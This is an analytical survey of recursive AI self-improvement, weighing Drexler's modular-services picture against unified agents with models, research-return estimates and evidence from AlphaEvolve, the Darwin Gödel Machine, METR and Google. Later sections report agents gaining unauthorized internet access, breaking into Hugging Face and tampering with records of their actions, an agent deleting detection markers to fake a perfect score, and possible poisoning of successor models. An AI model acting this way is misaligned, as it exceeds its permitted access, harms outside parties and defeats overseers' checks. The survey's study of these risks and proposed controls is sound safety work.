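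The second step is true almost by definition, but it leaves out the parts of research that people don't do themselves. Experiments need computing power, and training a leading model can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). A laboratory that replaced every researcher with software would still have to wait for the training to finish.

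The conclusion follows from the premises, but it does not show that progress would keep accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Good, who thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Each improvement may be harder to make than the last, even if a machine can do all the research.

Complete automation may not be necessary either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a model in which people always keep some share of the research tasks, yet progress can still accelerate indefinitely if that share shrinks fast enough. Drexler warned that focusing on full automation would distract from how partial automation speeds up further automation.

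### Why separate parts could improve faster

Teams can work on separate components at the same time. If a new translation component fails its tests, developers can keep the old one, and the code-writing component keeps working. Developers can also reuse tested components in new systems, and some techniques transfer between fields. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, uses "residual connections" inspired by work in computer vision.

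The economist Herbert Simon illustrated the value of stable groups of parts in 1962 with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so an interruption ruins only the group he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time they add a piece, Hora needs about 1,170 steps per watch on average and Tempus about 2.3 million.

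Developers can save a copy of any network during training, so they rarely lose work the way Tempus does. A failed upgrade is the closer parallel. In a composed system, developers can replace the faulty component, whereas retraining a single network to fix one skill may damage others.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, turned the same intuition into a model. A technology has many parts, each with a cost. At every attempt, an inventor picks a part at random and changes it, which gives new random costs to that part and to the others that depend on it. The inventor keeps the change only if the combined cost of the affected parts falls. In the long run, the total cost c after t attempts follows

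c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

Here d is the number of parts that each change affects, including the changed part itself, and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. When γ = 1, cutting the cost to a tenth takes 10 times as many attempts if every part stands alone (d = 1), and 100,000 times as many if each change affects five parts (d = 5).

The difference is so large because several random changes rarely turn out well together. Suppose new costs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and every part's cost has already fallen to 0.1. A new version of an isolated part is cheaper one time in ten. When a change affects five parts, the five new costs must add up to less than their current total of 0.5, which happens about once in 3,840 attempts.

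The long-run rate of improvement in this theoretical model does not depend on the number of parts. A collection of several hundred services could therefore improve as fast as a small one, provided each service affected few others. That condition may not hold for current AI, because if developers adapt most of their services from one base model, replacing it changes all of those services at once. However, researchers choose their experiments instead of changing parts at random, so the theoretical model probably overestimates how much coupling slows improvement.

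### Why separate parts could improve more slowly

In real technologies, some parts are more interdependent than others. McNerney and colleagues find that the slowest-improving part then comes to dominate the total cost and sets the long-run rate of improvement. Progress can become erratic, with long periods of little change and occasional large jumps when someone improves that part.

Amdahl's law applies to research too. If AI makes 90% of the work 100 times faster and leaves the rest alone, the overall gain is

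1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.2

Even infinitely fast services would make the whole process only ten times faster. A unified agent would also have to wait for experiments, so modular composition is at a disadvantage only where it adds slow steps of its own.

Cunningham and colleagues show how a slow part can stop a loop that seemed to be accelerating. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. After AI cuts that process's computing use by a factor of 100, training still needs 50.5% of the original computing power, and further work on the same process saves almost nothing. They call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". A spurt can also end because a part reaches its maximum efficiency. For example, low-level code that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can only improve twofold.

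AI will probably help most where researchers can check results easily, such as when making a model run faster. New network designs are harder to check. Recursive improvement might therefore speed up AI research services while leaving services for medicine or law far behind, especially if those fields lack data. A composed system could then very quickly get better at improving itself without becoming much more general.

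Fixed interfaces cause a different delay. In 1990, the management researchers Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark studied companies that made machines for printing circuits onto silicon. Established companies repeatedly lost their lead when a new generation of machines combined familiar parts in a new way. They had organized their teams and communications around the old arrangement, so they kept improving the parts and missed the importance of the new arrangement.

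Language technology went through a similar change when general models replaced many separate systems. A research loop that looked only for better translators and summarizers would have missed those models. Drexler's model allows for such a change because its research services can propose new architectures. But a radical proposal would have to compete against parts that developers had spent years tuning to fit together, and it might fail tests designed for the old division of tasks.

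Human checks can also limit the speed of the loop. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, emphasizes generation time, which is how long each cycle takes. Ord shows that progress can approach infinity by a fixed date, as many models imply it would, only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero, no matter how quickly the improvements grow. With a fixed generation time, progress can still be faster than exponential, but only because each generation brings a larger gain than the last.

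Suppose each generation takes 90 days of research and training, followed by a 14-day safety check. If AI makes the research and training ten times faster, a generation takes 23 days instead of 104. If it makes them 100 times faster, a generation still takes almost 15 days, nearly all of them spent on the check that originally added about 16% to the schedule.

Modular design can shorten some rounds of recursive improvement, because developers can upgrade a search tool or a planner without retraining the large model at the centre. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that developers might avoid waiting for long training runs by repeatedly improving one model after its initial training, though they do not know how far this can improve a model.

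### When the loop accelerates

The loop speeds up if researchers improve faster than the problems get harder, and fades otherwise. Software efficiency is how much AI work developers get from a given amount of computing power. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r = 2, doubling all the research ever done makes the software four times as efficient.

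Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the speed of research, but the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2, the next doubling requires 1.78 times as much research at twice the speed, so it takes 89% as long. With r = 0.8, it requires 2.38 times as much research and takes 19% longer. If the first doubling takes six months, the tenth takes about two months in the first case and more than two years in the second.

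Taken literally, the model with r = 1.2 implies infinitely many doublings within about four and a half years. Ord treats such results as a sign that the model will stop matching reality at some earlier point. Until then, it could still describe a large rise in capability well.

The calculation also assumes complete automation. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of three links in the loop: the return to research (r), the effect of more capable AI on research effort, and the effect of more efficient algorithms on capability. If r = 1.2 but a 1% rise in capability adds only 0.7% to research effort, and the third link has a strength of 1, the product is 0.84 and progress slows. Their rough calibration suggests the loop is still below the threshold but getting stronger.

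Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that correspond closely to Drexler's design. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, which rises when developers build services for new tasks. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Both have to improve fast enough, because the slower one limits the overall pace. New services alone spread the same chips over more tasks, and greater efficiency alone leaves people as the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't yet do.

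Composing automated researchers from specialists that cost a tenth as much to run would let a laboratory run ten times as many at once. This is a large but one-time gain. For recursive improvement to keep accelerating, each round of research has to make the next generation of specialists cheaper or better by enough to offset the growing difficulty of further improvements.

Tadepalli also criticizes models that treat researchers as interchangeable. In such models, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same problem arises for the expectation that many limited components could replace a few exceptional researchers. Tadepalli's model avoids this problem for research as a whole but still lets quantity replace quality within each task.

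### Estimates of the return to research

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three fields by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, their measure of research effort. Tadepalli instead measured efficiency mainly by the computing power needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance. In this calibration, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so r is only slightly above 1. Tadepalli compares this result with earlier estimates, including Davidson and Houlden's for computer vision and Erdil and colleagues' for chess programs.

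| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (efficiency when running) | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below 1. For reinforcement learning, Ho and Whitfill's 90% interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives higher estimates of the loop's strength, from 1 to 4.

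Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible range for each input, and both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli does not treat this as a probability, because the inputs come from noisy historical data. The evidence that efficiency matters more than the other condition is firmer. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws, and knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

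The data have serious weaknesses. They count papers about language and staff at AI companies, which leaves out ideas from computer vision and academic research. If research effort outside the companies grew more slowly than effort inside them, the true r would be higher than the estimate. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same period, and some software improvements work well only at large scale, which would make the estimates too high for a loop running on fixed hardware.

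The need for experiments could be the tightest constraint. In one calculation, Ho and Whitfill assume that computing power contributes about two-thirds of research output and that its supply stays fixed while AI labour grows. These assumptions cut r to about a third of its previous value and put all their estimates below 1. In the baseline analysis of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that labour could substitute well for research computing. But Chan and colleagues report that the same evidence points against an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. A modular design would help much more if developers could test a component on its own with a small experiment than if they could judge it only inside the full system.

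Chan and colleagues work out what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would mean if nothing else held research back. They assume efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. With average values for the three fields, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster in about a year and a half.

Those averages imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.6. Most models limit the increase to a doubling, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. With that limit and the same r, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. This correction matters little compared with the uncertainty about r.

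None of these estimates compares modular systems with unified ones. The historical data come from thousands of people improving separate techniques, which resembles Drexler's loop, but much of what they improved was single large networks. The estimates therefore show that a distributed research process might accelerate, but not whether it would accelerate faster if it produced modular systems.

### One leader or many suppliers

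A fast improvement loop could raise the abilities of a whole industry together or put one developer far ahead of the rest. In a debate that began in 2008, Yudkowsky argued for a local takeoff, in which one initially small system improves itself so quickly that it far surpasses all others. The economist Robin Hanson thought this unlikely because innovation is rarely "lumpy". *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* (Bergal, 2019) describes lumpiness as how much AI advances through a few big improvements instead of many small ones.

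Yudkowsky later cited AlphaZero as strong evidence against Hanson. It mastered Go and chess by playing against itself, without needing to retrace what people had learned about the games. Hanson replied that one large advance, like one large earthquake, should barely change anyone's estimate of how often large ones happen.

In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson welcomes Drexler's report as a related argument about tasks. Drexler's critics expect it to be efficient for one large service to do many tasks. Hanson compares this with Marx's prediction that a few giant companies would take over the economy. Companies do make some things themselves, particularly when the work needs close coordination or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, he argues, smaller units tend to be more efficient. If large AI companies are dangerous, he would begin by removing policies that favour size, such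 as regulations with high fixed costs.

Hanson has been more convincing about innovation than about tasks. Genewein and colleagues attribute gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small changes that build on one another, and less to breakthroughs such as the Transformer. But general language models handle many tasks in one large system, as Drexler's critics predicted.

Steady innovation also need not spread widely. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI can match top researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's existing computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. The whole improvement loop could then run inside that company, even if it consisted of hundreds of separate services.

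A faster loop would also make a given delay matter more. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that open models trail the best closed models by four months. If the best closed models improved ten times faster and the delay stayed at four months, the gap would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. Many suppliers can share the gains only if they learn of improvements quickly enough to keep up.

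In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo argues that unified agents would eventually overtake composed systems even if the composed systems came first. He expects the agents to have a more efficient internal structure and to work harder at improving themselves. The second reason is weaker, because a company can put as much effort as it likes into research even if no component has the goal of improving itself. Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson quotes, takes a middle position. He suspects a unified agent would be "more visionary and eager to improve", and that human checks might delay a cancer cure by hours or months.

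"Eventually" could also be a long time. Suppose the composed system is 1,000 times as efficient when the unified agent appears, a lead of about ten doublings. If the agent doubles its efficiency every five months and the composed system every six, the agent would take about 25 years to catch up. It would catch up much sooner if the difference in speed were larger, or if r were well above 1 for the agent alone. But developers could copy the agent's improvements into the composed system, so Ngo's conclusion requires the agent to have a lasting advantage that they cannot transfer.

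### Oversight outside the loop

Developers who want to win such a race have an incentive to remove people from the loop. Drexler argues that they can do this without giving up oversight. He separates basic research, which produces algorithms and training methods, from applications that act on the world. Basic research can run quickly because its products have no direct effect until someone builds them into an application, and developers can then test applications more slowly.

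Drexler distinguishes three roles for people in the improvement loop. Participants do some of the research, so the loop may have to wait for them. Guides set the research goals and judge the results. Monitors watch the flow of information, the use of resources and the abilities of finished components, and step in if something looks wrong. He argues that guidance and monitoring need not slow the loop, because it can continue while people do them.

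An advantage of separating development from use is that a person reviewing a new training method does not have to approve every experiment that led to it. But if development never pauses for review, feedback arrives late. If the research services produce a new generation every day and reviewers take a week to find a flaw, they may have to discard six later generations that inherited it. A modular design can make this easier by providing clear records of which components went into which systems.

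Research is also less securely separated from the outside world than Drexler assumed. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI was running roughly 1,200 internal agents on cybersecurity tests, each in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. OpenAI had not released these agents as a product, so checks on finished applications would have come too late.

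A faulty research service could also do damage without being deployed outside the laboratory. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. In Drexler's loop, a service that prepared training data might pass a hidden flaw to every component trained on it. The independent critics he relies on might miss the flaw if they shared a base model with that service.

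Chan and colleagues propose stronger controls, such as outside evaluation before a company uses a new system internally, isolated networks for some research, and limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period. The evaluations and limits deliberately slow recursive improvement by adding pauses to the cycle. The faster the research becomes, the more progress a company gives up during each pause, so competitors would need a way to verify that all of them were pausing.

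## What automated AI research shows so far

AI developers have already built parts of this loop. The best-documented systems each improve one well-defined part of an AI system, so readers can trace who set the goal, how the result was checked, and whether the gain helped with the next round.

### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Google's Gemini models to improve programs. A person gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that runs and scores each new version. The Gemini models propose edits, and the system includes some of the highest-scoring versions in later prompts.

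In one project, the program was a kernel, the low-level code that tells a chip how to carry out an operation such as multiplying matrices. Engineers chose the goal of making it faster. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that AlphaEvolve sped up this kernel, which is part of Gemini's software, by 23% and cut Gemini's overall training time by about 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%.

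AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it benefits from faster Gemini training, but 1% of a three-month training run is less than a day. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovered about 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres, and Genewein and colleagues credit it with faster matrix multiplication methods and better circuits for production chips. These savings add up, but none makes AlphaEvolve much better at finding further improvements.

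AlphaEvolve is close to what Drexler meant by a development service, since it takes a bounded task, returns a program and stops. But the component that proposes the edits is a broad general model. The evaluator and the marked lines of code keep that model to its task. They also restrict AlphaEvolve to problems for which someone can write an evaluator, and nobody knows how to write one that scores whether a new research direction is worth pursuing.

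### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues described in 2025, is closer to the older picture of a program that rewrites itself. It is a coding agent that consists of a language model and a scaffold, and it edits the scaffold. Its name refers to a theoretical machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test:

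1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads the records of tasks it failed and proposes a change to its own code.
3. It makes the change, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of coding problems in several programming languages. The useful changes were ordinary, such as letting the agent view part of a file instead of all of it, or having it write several solutions and choose the best.

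Here the gain fed back directly, because each improved agent could write the next change. A version in which the original agent made every change improved less, so some of the gain came from letting improved agents make the changes. But the language model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout, and people chose the benchmarks and wrote the procedure for selecting agents.

The test was also open to cheating. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from claiming to have run software tests they had not run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' program used to detect false claims. A system that can edit its own code needs a checker it cannot edit. Hyland and colleagues likewise recommend separating proposal from approval in composed systems.

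### Systems that change the model

At least one system has gone further than rewriting a scaffold. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" another model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Post-training is any training after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. People still had to supervise much of the company's research.

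Sol trained a different model instead of rewriting itself, which is how Drexler expected improvement to work. The process would become recursive if Luna, or a later model that Luna helped build, could do the same job better than Sol.

Google gives AI agents some of the computing power for its next models. Koray Kavukcuoglu, head of Google DeepMind since August 2026, said in November that agents were using it to run experiments for future generations of Gemini. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), he also said that a complete loop without people was still far off, and Google has not disclosed how much computing power the agents control. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that people across the industry still chose the research goals.

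Training data provides a less visible form of feedback. Genewein and colleagues think models are plausibly already creating or selecting better data for their successors. The gain would then be in the next model's weights, though its size is hard to judge from outside.

### Faster progress on tasks with checkable answers

Evidence about the whole loop is less direct. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the time horizons of AI models on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year.

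This measures what models can do, and it does not separate the contribution of AI systems doing research from that of people, money and chips. If AI research were increasingly speeding up AI progress, the doubling time should get shorter. An earlier version of the plot showed a doubling about every four months, but METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, so the small difference between the two versions is weak evidence of acceleration.

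The new tasks included designing evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring, which people did for both AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

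Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields, which lets developers use reinforcement learning. Another measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up, but it had too little early data to rule one out. Services that write and test code may therefore be improving much faster than any service that could choose the goals.

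### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up a whole laboratory comes from Anthropic. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. They compared the company's progress since October 2025 with its earlier rate, relying partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results.

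| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Yet AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without help. If both findings are right, a laboratory can double its pace while people still direct the central work. Drexler seems to have been right to warn that focusing on full automation would distract from the effects of partial automation.

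Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public data are less persuasive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could show a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. The change in pace becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

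In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of this account put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. One private indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

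### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI has to speed up researchers by far more than a factor of two to double the overall pace. In this argument, a model's capability depends on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. When two quantities are multiplied, their exponential growth rates add. Let a be the old growth rate from algorithms and c the growth rate of training compute, which has not changed. To double the total, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of

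[2(a + c) − c] / a = 2 + c/a

Genewein and colleagues cite annual growth of about fourfold in the compute used for the largest training runs and threefold to sixfold in algorithmic efficiency. Those figures put the factor between 2.8 and 3.3. Cotra estimates it at 2.5 to 3, but widens this to 2 to 3 because the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Speeding it up by a factor of 2 to 3 then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the labour figure is now about 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. A figure of 10 means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day, which hiring more people might never match.

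The estimate depends on the assumption about experiments, and staff may misjudge their own productivity. If it is roughly right, a laboratory would gain little from cheaper components alone. A team of specialists that doubled the labour supply again would speed up algorithmic progress by only about 40%, because the experiments would not get faster.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers whether the acceleration will reinforce itself. He divides the loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He concludes that the first link is much stronger than he had thought. His view of the second has changed little, because doubling the pace without running short of computing power rules out the most severe bottlenecks but not ones that appear later. He thinks the third link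 is somewhat stronger too, since part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier.

Davidson therefore expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. This view is sensible because the data cover a single year at one company and are mostly secret.

### Two accounts from Google

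Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in October, seemed to contradict both METR's findings and Google's own chief. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components of the research with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

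Six weeks later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Kavukcuoglu considered recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

AI can do much of the work without directing the research, as the figures on code show. AI produced more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, and the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet about 88% of changes still needed a person to guide or contribute to them. If the 91% and 88% figures cover the same set of changes, at least 79% of changes had both heavy AI involvement and human help.

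AI can also be a major factor in progress without speeding it up. Suppose a laboratory's ten researchers raise its index by 10 points in one year, and the next 10 points require twice as much work. If AI does half of that work, the index rises at the same rate as before. Google's steady index and Kavukcuoglu's remark would then both be accurate.

The two accounts may also concern different things. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, each with a different balance of speed and depth. A laboratory can release more versions of one family without improving its best version any faster. Three of the four came after Argon, the model the safety report assessed, so the laboratory's position could have changed a little since then.

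This reconciliation fails if Kavukcuoglu meant that AI had pushed Gemini's capabilities above their earlier trend, because he would then have disagreed with the October report, at least about Argon. No published figure can settle the question. Faisal notes that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" came from the *Financial Times*'s summary of its interview with Kavukcuoglu, not from a direct quotation. The interview included no estimate of how much the technique had helped.

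Google and Anthropic could both be right about their own laboratories, because they use different indexes and Anthropic may have gained more from AI than Google has. METR's lower estimate for all developers fits that explanation, but METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would exaggerate its acceleration.

### How closely this resembles Drexler's picture

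Drexler was more accurate about how this work would be organized than about which systems would do it. As he expected, improvement comes from many tools, teams and experiments, and it sped up before AI could do all the work. People still choose most of the goals. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, the clearest case of a system that modifies itself, rewrote only the software around a model that other people had trained.

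At Google, Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's edits, write most of the production code and run experiments, whereas Drexler expected automated research to use diverse, specialized tools. A better Gemini can improve all these roles at once, which may speed up AI research more than upgrading separate tools would. Any flaws in Gemini also affect all these roles.

The role of agents departs further from Drexler's model, which treats them as one class of product that the research delivers. He denied that they were a natural or necessary engine of progress. Laboratories now put agents in charge of experiments and give them computing power to use. This shows that developers who wanted fast progress chose agents when they had the option, but it does not prove that agents are necessary, since a laboratory might get similar results from bounded services. Agents can also exceed the limits their developers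 set, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face.

None of these results compares a research system made of constrained components with a unified system given the same compute. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine used different models on different problems, so their scores are not comparable. METR compared Anthropic with its own past. The Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed-editor experiment tested whether recursion helped, but not whether dividing the work among constrained components would have done better.

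A direct test would compare two systems with the same base model, budget and goal, such as training a small model to score well on tasks neither system had seen. One would be a single agent with every tool and permission. The other would have separate components to propose changes, run experiments and judge the results, each with only the information and access it needed. Each system would then use the model it had trained in the next round, because a design that falls behind in the first round might improve faster over five. The budget would have to include the messages and checks between components, and every round would need new training runs. Researchers could afford this with small models, but the results might not hold for large ones.
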